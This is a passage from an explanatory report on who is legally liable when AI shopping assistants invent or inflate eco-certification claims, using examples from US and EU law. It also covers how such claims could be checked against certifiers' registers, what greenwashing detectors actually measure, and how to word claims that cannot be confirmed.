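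Section 230 protects companies only from liability for other people's information. The act defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When a model writes "GOTS-certified" and no source contains the claim, the company cannot point to another author. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have argued that it does not protect text from generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

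The contrary argument is that a model is a neutral tool that rearranges what others have written in response to a user's request, as a search engine does when it shows an excerpt. This argument is more persuasive when an assistant quotes a product listing than when it invents a certificate. No federal appeals court appears to have settled the question.

Inflated claims fall in between. In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022), people sued a background-check service that had allegedly rewritten criminal records in a misleading way. A federal appeals court held that section 230 did not protect the service at that stage of the case, because the service itself had allegedly introduced the inaccuracies. By the same reasoning, a marketplace could keep its protection if its assistant quoted "30% recycled polyester", but lose it if the assistant shortened this to "recycled polyester".

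Defamation suits against AI companies have most directly tested liability for invented statements, but they have done little to clarify section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because of OpenAI's warnings, and that the host had shown neither fault nor damage. The activist Robby Starbuck settled a similar claim against Meta in 2025, so that case produced no ruling.

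Another plaintiff, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric, sued Google after an AI overview wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. Defamation law can cover a false accusation like this because it harms the company it names. A false green credential makes the company look better, so the jacket's maker would have no reason to complain. Haufe's *Google ist für KI-generierte Texte unmittelbar verantwortlich* explains that the Munich ruling protected the publishers' reputation, so the same limit applies there.

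These laws could still help a certified business. If an assistant told travellers that a hotel had no sustainability certificate when it did, the hotel could argue that the error had damaged its reputation. It would have a better case if the answer implied that the hotel had lied about having one.

American buyers would have to rely mainly on state consumer laws to challenge a false credential. A competitor could sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trade marks and false advertising, but would have to show that the answer was commercial advertising or promotion and that it damaged the competitor's sales or reputation.

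### Five answers about one jacket

Suppose five different systems tell a shopper that the example jacket is GOTS-certified. The shopper's legal position varies a great deal depending on which system made the claim, even though the jacket's certification status is the same in every case.

| What happened | Who is most exposed | Who could sue | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retailer's assistant invents the credential | The retailer, as deployer | Authorities, consumer associations, competitors, buyers, the mark's owner | Fairly settled |
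| A marketplace's assistant relays a seller's false claim | The seller, and possibly the marketplace | The same groups against the seller, with less certainty against the marketplace | Clear for the seller only |
| A general-purpose assistant invents it and earns nothing from the sale | The assistant's provider, if anyone | Authorities and consumer associations have better prospects than competitors | Unsettled |
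| A general-purpose assistant invents it and earns commission | The assistant's provider | Probably competitors as well | Untested, but stronger |
| An AI overview invents it | The search company | Mainly businesses that the error harms | German courts disagree |

The retailer is the most exposed to liability. The Hamm judgment, the Canadian decision and the British guidance all suggest that the deployer is responsible, and section 230 offers little protection because the retailer's own system wrote the claim. The company that supplied the model is much less likely to be liable to the shopper, who had no dealings with it. In the Hamm case, the association sued only Aesthetify, and the court held the clinic responsible for the outside developer's work as well as its own.

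A marketplace seller who falsely lists a product as "GOTS-certified" is liable for that claim, whatever the assistant does with it. The marketplace can use the defence available to hosts for the stored listing. Under the Digital Services Act, though, it can lose that defence in consumer law if it presents information in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe the marketplace supplied it. An assistant's statement that "This jacket is GOTS-certified" could have that effect, while "The seller states that this jacket is GOTS-certified" would be much less likely to. The wording may therefore decide whether the marketplace shares the seller's liability, although no court seems to have applied the provision to an assistant.

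A marketplace also loses the hosting defence if it knows that a listing is illegal and leaves it up. If its assistant identifies a label as false, as Amazon's and Walmart's did in the Columbia study, a claimant might argue that the company therefore knows. That argument is at least coherent if a chatbot's statements are its operator's conduct, as in Hamm, but companies would answer that a person has to be aware of the problem. A company can avoid the dispute by passing such findings to staff who can remove the listing.

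The largest gap in liability arises when a general-purpose assistant invents a claim that no one paid for. The jacket's seller said nothing false. The provider can argue, as in the Berlin case, that it has no stake in the sale, and its answer may not legally count as a commercial practice. A rival jacket maker would also face the problem that it does not compete with an AI company. A consumer association does not have to be a competitor, as the Hamm case shows. It could ask a court to decide whether accurate-looking answers promote the provider's own service, a question the Berlin judges did not fully address. If they do, the association could win even though the provider has no interest in selling jackets. If not, the misled shopper may have no one to sue under consumer law.

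Several of the reasons the search company won in Berlin would no longer apply if an AI provider earned commission on sales, because the provider would have a contract with the merchant and a share of the sale. LG Berlin II distinguished its case from an earlier Federal Court of Justice case about a hotel review site, whose operator earned money from bookings and competed for them. A provider that is paid when somebody buys a jacket its assistant recommended looks more like the operator of that site than like a search engine. A rival retailer could then reasonably argue that it competes with the provider for the same sale.

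The merchant who pays the commission is not automatically liable for a claim the assistant made up. In 2023 the Federal Court of Justice declined to hold Amazon responsible for a misleading mattress advertisement by an affiliate, an independent website that earned commission by sending customers to Amazon. The affiliate was running its own business rather than part of Amazon's. A merchant that supplied wording for the assistant, or could correct its answers, would be more likely to be held liable.

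In Germany, liability for AI overviews currently depends partly on the court and partly on who complains. An outdoor brand that loses customers to a jacket that an overview falsely describes as certified could send Google the evidence and, if nothing changed, cite the Hamburg and Munich rulings on attribution. The brand would still need a legal right of its own, since the overview did not disparage it. The Frankfurt court's antitrust reasoning might provide one if the brand could show that the false answer obstructed its business.

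Anyone who complains also has to prove what the system wrote. AI overviews may differ each time someone searches, and in Munich Google disputed that the texts had appeared as the publishers described. The publishers won that point with saved copies and emails from the time. A shopper who notices a false credential should keep a dated screenshot that includes the question.

### What can the owner of a certification mark do?

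Certifiers have an interest in stopping assistants from saying that uncertified products carry their labels. They know which products qualify, and many own trade marks in their names and logos. Their case is strongest against a retailer whose assistant uses the mark to sell the retailer's own stock, because that use is clearly part of the retailer's commercial communication.

Marketplaces are more exposed to liability than they used to be. In 2022, in cases that the shoe designer Christian Louboutin brought against Amazon, the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace may itself be using a trade mark in an outside seller's listing if a reasonably attentive user would connect the mark with the marketplace's own services. Relevant factors include whether the marketplace presents all offers uniformly, puts its logo on each of them, and stores and delivers the goods. A recommendation from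 the marketplace's own assistant could well be another factor.

If the certifier sued over an answer from an unpaid assistant or an AI overview, the provider could cite the Berlin ruling that the search company does not use the marks it mentions. The certifier could reply that the perfume case was about naming a brand for comparison, whereas a false certification leads buyers to believe that the mark's owner has approved the product. The harm is clearer than in the perfume case, but the certifier would still have to show that the provider had used the mark in its own commercial communication.

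In the United States, section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, so it would not stop a certifier from suing for trade mark infringement, even if the model only relayed someone else's environmental claim. The certifier would still have to prove infringement, including that people were likely to be misled about whether it had approved the product.

### What disclaimers change

A general notice such as "AI can make mistakes" gives a deployer in Europe little protection from liability. The Hamm judges did not accept that consumers discount what a chatbot writes, and the Munich judges held that a statement is not excused because users can check it. Google might argue in a future case that a prominent warning changes the result, since the Munich court mentioned that the overview had none. But a warning would not address the court's comparison of the overview to a headline, which can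 mislead people who never read further.

The American evidence is more favourable to AI companies, because OpenAI's warnings helped it win against Walters. But that case was unusual in that the journalist had material that contradicted the answer, had seen the warnings and soon established that the accusation was untrue. A shopper who asks about a jacket normally has nothing to compare the answer with. Defamation also depends on whether a reader would take the words as fact about a person, whereas the FTC looks at the overall impression a claim makes on consumers and does not accept small print as a remedy for a false one.

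Qualifying the particular claim is much more useful than putting a standing notice under the chat box, which leaves the false sentence unchanged. "I found no certificate for this jacket" gives the shopper different information from "This jacket is GOTS-certified" and leaves the company with less to defend.

### What supplier contracts change

A contract between a shop and its AI supplier determines which of them ultimately pays, but the shopper can still claim against the shop. Hiring an outside developer did not help Aesthetify in court. The CMA advises businesses to discuss consumer law with suppliers before buying a system, because the business will be responsible for it afterwards.

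Contracts with merchants protect an AI company better when its model repeats a merchant's false claim than when the model invents one. A merchant that entered a false certificate in ChatGPT's product feed has broken its warranty to OpenAI. If the merchant's data were accurate and the model added the certificate, the merchant has not broken the contract, and OpenAI has no one to pass the loss to. A shop that uses another company's model would need a clause making the supplier cover losses from false product statements, and should check whether a cap on the supplier's liability makes that clause worthless.

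For a business that uses a chatbot, the right to have its supplier change the system quickly may be worth more than compensation. In German practice, correcting a false statement does not usually remove the presumed risk of repetition, which is why Aesthetify lost even though it had repaired its chatbot more than a year before the judgment. To remove that risk, it would have needed to sign an undertaking not to repeat the statement, backed by a penalty. Such a promise is risky when a chatbot can give the same answer in different words, unless the supplier must adjust the instructions and filters at short notice and test that the false claim has gone.

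## How can an assistant check a green claim before stating it?

An assistant could check its draft before anyone sees it by comparing each environmental credential with the seller's original data and the certifier's register. If the supplier only adds a filter after a complaint, it does nothing for shoppers who have already read the false claim. The procedure below is an untested proposal. It depends on registers that vary a lot in quality, and it works much better for some kinds of claim than for others.

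### Six steps

1. Extract every eco-credential from the draft, including badges, comparisons such as "greener" and headings such as "Certified jackets".
2. Classify each one as a certification ("GOTS-certified"), a measurable fact ("30% recycled") or a bare adjective ("eco-conscious").
3. Look up each certification in the certifier's register, by licence number and by product.
4. Check that the entry covers this finished product, and not just the company, a fabric or a component. Check the dates too.
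5. Compare each measurable fact with the seller's full text, including which part of the product it describes. For an adjective, look for a stated reason.
6. State what the register confirms, attribute what only the seller asserts, narrow what is true of only a part, and drop the rest.

Ordinary software should run the search in step 3 because a database query returns an entry or nothing, whereas a model that relies on memory can produce a guess. Step 5 needs the seller's full text because a shortened title may omit the percentage.

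Suppose a shopper asks for a certified rain jacket under $150, and the assistant drafts "This GOTS-certified jacket is made of recycled polyester and is an eco-conscious choice at $129." The listing gives no licence number, so the assistant searches the GOTS database for the brand and finds a certificate. This doesn't confirm the claim, because step 4 shows that the certificate covers cotton T-shirts, not the jacket. The assistant therefore drops the certification claim. It changes "recycled polyester" to "30% recycled polyester" and attributes the figure to the seller, since nobody independent has checked it. It also removes "eco-conscious", because the seller's only apparent reason for the term is the recycled share, which the answer already gives.

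The assistant then tells the shopper, "According to the seller, this $129 jacket is 30% recycled and 70% new polyester. I found no environmental certification for it, so it may not be what you asked for." The last clause is necessary because recommending the jacket to someone who asked for a certified one implies that it is certified, even if the assistant never says so.

Even an imperfect lookup could help a lot. In the earlier illustration, where one certification claim in three was false, a lookup that stopped nine in ten of the false claims and kept the true ones would cut the false share to about one in twenty.

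### Which registers can software query?

Some large registers offer product data that software can read. The European Commission's *EU Ecolabel Product Catalogue* is available as a download or through an API, which lets one program request data from another. ENERGY STAR, the American efficiency programme, has an API that lists more than 45,000 models by model number, with daily updates according to its *Products Tools and Resources*. Blue Angel, Germany's ecolabel, has a free daily data service covering more than 70,000 products, according to its *E-commerce*. The service is for registered online retailers and marketplaces, so a retailer's assistant could use it, but a general-purpose assistant might not qualify.

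The fourth is EPREL, the EU's energy-label database. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/994* (2024) requires its public data to be available through an API. Manufacturers must register a model before selling it in the EU, and since October 2024 they have had to prove their identity first. This confirms who supplied the figures but doesn't show that they are right. The European Commission's *EPREL* describes the performance data as provided by the manufacturer, and lets anyone report an error.

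GOTS, FSC and OEKO-TEX (a group of textile-testing institutes with several labels) have public search pages. These are harder to use to check a particular product because the entries mostly describe companies or broad groups of goods.

Global Standard, which runs GOTS, warns that an entry in its database is not definitive proof that a company is certified. It directs users to the certificate attached to the entry and, if they still have doubts, to the certifier. The certificate may cover only one stage of production. For example, Control Union's *Scope Certificate* (2023) for the fabric maker Ocean Lanka includes dyed knitted fabric of 90% organic cotton and 10% elastane. If an uncertified factory sews that fabric into a shirt, the seller might still advertise the shirt as "made from GOTS certified fabric". Global Standard treats this as the seller's own claim, which its system cannot verify.

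A search by brand can also miss a genuine certification. Retailers don't always need their own GOTS certificate, so the label on a certified shirt may carry the supplier's name or licence number. An assistant needs that number, but online listings often leave it out.

A company's FSC certification also doesn't mean that everything it sells is certified. An assistant can use FSC UK's *Search* to check whether a certificate is valid and which types of certified product its holder can supply. But a certificate that Soil Association Certification (2024) issued to the British firm Bell Ingram carries a warning that it is not evidence that any particular product is certified. The Australian Department of Agriculture tells importers that certified suppliers can sell uncertified products too.

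A missing entry therefore means different things in different registers.

| Register | What a match shows | What a missing entry suggests |
|---|---|---|
| EU Ecolabel catalogue | The product has a licence | Little, because licence holders must add products themselves |
| Blue Angel product data | The product has a licence | Little, if the manufacturer left out the barcode |
| ENERGY STAR lists | The model is certified | Probably uncertified, if the model number is right |
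| EPREL | The manufacturer declared this energy class | A wrong model name or an unverified supplier |
| GOTS database | A company can handle certain products under the standard | Little, because the certificate may belong to a supplier |
| FSC database | A company can supply certain certified products | Little, for the same reason |
| OEKO-TEX Label Check | A certificate exists for a group of articles | Possibly a mistyped number |

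### Lapsed licences and mismatched names

OEKO-TEX certificates last one year. According to Hohenstein's *How to Read OEKO-TEX Certificates and Check Their Validity*, a search by certificate number returns one of three results: valid, expired or withdrawn. But one result on the OEKO-TEX site, for a certificate that covers articles from bathrobes to quilt covers, gives the validity as "currently under review". An assistant should report that status instead of calling the products "certified".

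A shop's listing can easily be out of date after an FSC certificate is suspended. FSC's *Company Response* (2026) explains that FSC updates its public database but does not directly notify every certified company further down the supply chain. The suspended company has three days to tell its certified customers. An assistant should therefore check the database when asked, or use a recent copy and give its date. FSC also lets users download time-stamped records, which would help a shop prove later what the database showed.

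An expired certificate doesn't always make the claim false, because the jacket may have been in a warehouse since before the expiry date. The Australian guide tells importers to check that the certificate was valid for the period of supply. Similarly, Global Standard allows companies to keep selling finished, correctly labelled goods after it suspends the certifier. An assistant rarely knows when a garment was made, so it may have to answer that the certificate expired in March and that the seller should confirm whether it covered this stock.

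A shop and a register may use different names for the same product. The shop may call it "Trail Rain Jacket, navy" while the register has only "TR-200". Barcodes would solve most of this, but manufacturers don't have to enter them in EPREL, and Blue Angel supplies them only where manufacturers have provided them. Under EU Ecolabel guidance, licence holders should add a common identifier so that online shops can match their products. A licence number alone is not enough to identify a product, since one EU Ecolabel licence can cover several products in the same group, according to the European Commission's *Product Groups and Criteria*.

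Registers also contain mistakes. In slides on the ENERGY STAR database, Vokes (2014) acknowledged that certifiers sometimes omitted required data or entered incorrect information. The slides are old and give no error rate, but the problem probably persists where people still enter data by hand.

It is safer for an assistant to accept a match only on a barcode, an exact model number, or a licence number together with the product's name, and to treat everything else as unconfirmed. Accepting the closest name risks crediting the jacket with a related product's certificate.

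### Will digital product passports supply the facts?

An assistant usually can't check a measurable claim such as "30% recycled" in a certifier's register. The EU plans to solve this with digital product passports, standard electronic records that buyers and programs can open through a code on the product or through an online shop. In late 2026, most of the infrastructure is in place, but most passports have yet to be created.

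The Commission opened the passport registry on 20 July 2026, according to EU Retail Platform's *The Digital Product Passport Registry is now live* (2026). The registry holds product identifiers and related metadata. Manufacturers or authorised service providers keep the product information, according to GS1 in Europe's *European Commission Launches the Digital Product Passport Registry*. An assistant would therefore have to follow the identifier to another database. Textalks' *EU textile circularity moves from strategy to infrastructure* reports that six technical standards are already out, including ones for APIs and data exchange.

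Passports first become compulsory on 18 February 2027, for batteries in electric vehicles, e-bikes and e-scooters, and for certain industrial batteries. The Commission's guidance lists 71 pieces of information, some optional, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for new battery rules starting February 2027* (2026).

Digital product passports are not yet compulsory for clothing such as jackets. The European Commission plans to adopt the textile rules in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Textile Apparel and the Digital Product Passport (DPP)*. Companies will then need time to comply, and the European Outdoor Group does not expect a compulsory textile passport before 2029 (*DPP Registry goes live + Implementing Act published*). Rules for furniture are due in 2028 and for mattresses in 2029, according to A&O Shearman's *Navigating The EU's Ecodesign For Sustainable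 Products Regulation* (2026). The underlying law excludes food, although Which? found green claims in nearly half of the food and drink listings it collected.

A textile passport may include fibre composition, origin and repair information, but the Commission has not settled the contents. Fibre composition alone might not help with the jacket, because "100% polyester" does not distinguish recycled fibre from new. If the passport did give the recycled share, the figure would be easier to find than in a product description, and a named company would be responsible for it. But the company that puts the garment on the market supplies the passport, so unless the rules required someone else to check the figure, an assistant should attribute it to the company.

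Machine-readable certification fields are already in use on a small scale. The 2024 version of Google's *Certification [certification] attribute* describes the field as being for certifications "required by local regulations", so it is of little use for a jacket. According to Google's *Certification [certification]*, sellers can also put the same information into their web pages with Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that software can read. The certification code is the useful part because it points to a register entry that someone else can check. A field that contained only "GOTS: yes" would just repeat the seller's claim.

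OpenAI's guide to product feeds also covers the data that goes into ChatGPT. Only approved partners can currently send these feeds. Even good data would not settle how the assistant should word a claim that the data doesn't support.

### What greenwashing detectors measure

When a claim is only a bare adjective, an assistant has nothing to look up and would have to recognise greenwashing without a source. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 works on whether language models can do this, mostly in companies' climate reports. Performance is usually measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged passages that deserved a flag with the share of passages deserving a flag that the model found. A perfect score is 100.

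| What the model had to recognise | ClimateBERT, a language model trained on climate text | A simpler word-based method |
|---|---|---|
| An environmental claim | 84 | 71 |
| A commitment or action | 81 | 76 |
| Specific as opposed to vague wording | 77 | 75 |

A method that essentially counts words came within two points of the language model at telling specific text from vague text, which suggests that both rely heavily on telltale vocabulary. The scores are good enough to help with the first two steps of the check, but not to rely on alone. A model with an F1 of 84 would miss about one environmental claim in six if it made as many misses as false alarms. A plain search for "certified" and the names of known labels would catch some of the missed claims. Larger recent models may do better, although GPT-4o's accuracy was a similar 82% when Which? used it to look for green claims in product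 listings.

None of these scores shows how well a model detects greenwashing itself. Calamai and colleagues found no dataset of verified greenwashing cases, so researchers have tested models on related tasks, such as recognising vague commitments.

An attempt to go further shows why this matters. Capetz, Chance and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Language Models to Detect Greenwashing*, had experts label ten passages of climate-related text. They described each passage by four yes-or-no features, each counted as 1 or 0, and fitted a formula to the experts' labels:

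score = 0.71 × positive tone + 0.14 × commitment − 0.86 × specific wording − 0.71 × hedging

They used the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), to convert the score to a number between 0 and 1, and treated a result above 0.67 as a greenwashing risk. They then labeled a larger set of passages with the formula and trained models on them. On reports from six companies, the best model reached 86% accuracy but an F1 of only 0.67, or 67 on the scale above. Most passages counted as low risk, so a model could achieve high accuracy while rarely flagging a risk. These figures measure agreement with the formula, not with the facts or with an expert's reading of each report.

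The formula was not meant for shopping answers, but it can be applied to the jacket. "This is an eco-conscious jacket" has a positive tone and none of the other features. It scores 0.71, which converts to 0.6704, just above the threshold, so the formula flags it. "This jacket is GOTS-certified" is positive and specific, so it scores −0.15, which converts to 0.46. The formula clears it even though the claim is false.

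A better formula would not fix this, because "This jacket is GOTS-certified" reads the same whether it is true or false, and a detector that reads only the sentence cannot tell the difference. A model given the fibre content and the standard's requirements could catch this particular lie, but it would be checking facts, not style. Capetz and colleagues ran into this problem with the oil company APA, which had very high emissions compared with similar companies. Neither the formula nor the model classed its report as a risk. Two of the ten original passages had identical features, yet the experts considered only one of them greenwashing, because the company admitted to bad performance in the other.

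### How should the answer word an unconfirmed claim?

The least disruptive policy is to repeat the claim and attribute it: "The seller describes this jacket as eco-conscious." The shopper learns who made the claim, and the assistant doesn't have to judge it. But the shopper still sees the claim, and EU law may not accept attribution as a defence when a seller's own assistant quotes the seller.

A stricter policy is to give only specific facts. The assistant would describe the jacket as "30% recycled polyester, according to the seller" and leave out "eco-conscious". This is the best default for most products because it gives shoppers something to compare and doesn't put honest sellers at a disadvantage. It can still mislead if the fact is trivial. "Recyclable cardboard packaging" is specific, but it would matter much less than the fact that a jacket is made of new polyester.

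The third option is to report that no certification turned up. This suits a shopper who asked for a certificate, but it would be tedious in every answer about a product. The assistant should say "I found no entry in the EU Ecolabel catalogue" rather than "This detergent has no ecolabel", because a missing entry in an incomplete catalogue doesn't show that the product lacks the label. Booking.com's guide warns developers about the same mistake.

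An assistant could combine these policies by giving specific facts by default, mentioning an adjective only if the shopper asks about it, and reporting the result of a register search whenever the question or the draft involves certification.

### Attribution may not be enough

Adding "the seller says" to a green claim may do little to make shoppers doubt it. In Khan and Hinterhuber's survey, purchasing managers offered about as much extra for products with unproven green claims as for certified products. If professionals don't discount unsupported claims, ordinary shoppers may not either.

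Adding "but gives no reason" would make the warning clearer. The assistant would have to read the whole listing first, and a shop may object because the addition could reduce sales. But it is fair to the seller, who can remove the criticism by adding a reason. If the assistant can't tell whether the seller gave a reason, dropping the adjective is safer than attributing it to the seller.

### What happens to products that cannot be confirmed?

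If an assistant mentioned only the certificates it could confirm, it would leave out some real ones. If it recommended only the products it could confirm, it would favour labels with convenient databases, regardless of the quality of their standards. Software can use a barcode to confirm an EU Ecolabel detergent in seconds, while confirming a GOTS shirt may require a number printed only on its hangtag.

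The assistant should distinguish between confirmed, contradicted and unconfirmed claims. A product with an unconfirmed claim can stay in the recommendations with a note such as "The seller says this shirt is GOTS-certified. You could check this with the licence number on its label." The seller can make the note unnecessary by adding the number to the listing. The assistant should treat a contradicted claim more firmly, and a shop's own assistant should also report it to someone who can correct the listing.

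Small producers are a harder case because some can't afford a certificate. Global Standard estimates that a company with one facility will pay a certifier between €1,200 and €3,000 a year, plus Global Standard's own annual fee. The certifier's charge comes to €2.40 to €6 a shirt for a workshop that sells 500 shirts a year, but only two to six cents a shirt for a single-site company that sells 50,000. EUbusiness' *EU Ecolabel gaining momentum* reports that small and medium-sized companies make up 57% of EU Ecolabel licence holders, so certification is not limited to large companies. But a medium-sized company can have more than 200 employees, so the figure is weak evidence that a workshop with three can afford certification.

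An assistant can reduce the unfairness by not treating certification as a general measure of environmental quality. If a shopper asks for a lower-impact shirt, the small workshop can compete on specific facts, such as its fibre content and where it sews the shirts, which the assistant labels as the workshop's own claims. If the shopper asks for a certified shirt, the workshop doesn't qualify, and the assistant would be wrong to include it without saying that it is uncertified.

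### Certified does not always mean better

A certificate shows that a product met certain criteria, which may be narrow or old. OEKO-TEX's Standard 100 covers harmful substances in textiles, so an assistant that calls a certified textile "sustainable" on that basis is overstating what the certificate shows, even if it looked up the certificate correctly.

A model can hold a valid ENERGY STAR label and be fairly ordinary for its category, because the criteria can become outdated. The programme typically reviews its criteria for many products once half of the models on the market carry the label, so that it continues to identify the efficient ones. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency has not worked on updating the criteria since early 2025 and is handing the main responsibility for the programme to the Department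 of Energy by July 2027. An assistant can accurately say that a labelled fridge "meets the ENERGY STAR criteria", but it needs to compare energy figures before calling the fridge "one of the most efficient". The programme's own data would often allow that comparison.

The certifier can also be too lenient. In March 2026, FSC answered questions about Samise, a timber company in the Brazilian state of Pará. According to the questions, auditors recommended in January 2024 that the certifier suspend Samise's certificate over unresolved major failings, but the certifier declined. FSC did not dispute this and referred the matter to the certifier. It reported that the certificate ended in March 2026. An assistant that consulted the register just after the 2024 decision would presumably have found a valid certificate and reported it correctly. The check in step 3 can establish what a certifier decided,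 but a shopper needs other evidence, such as audit reports or investigations by journalists, to judge whether the decision was sound.
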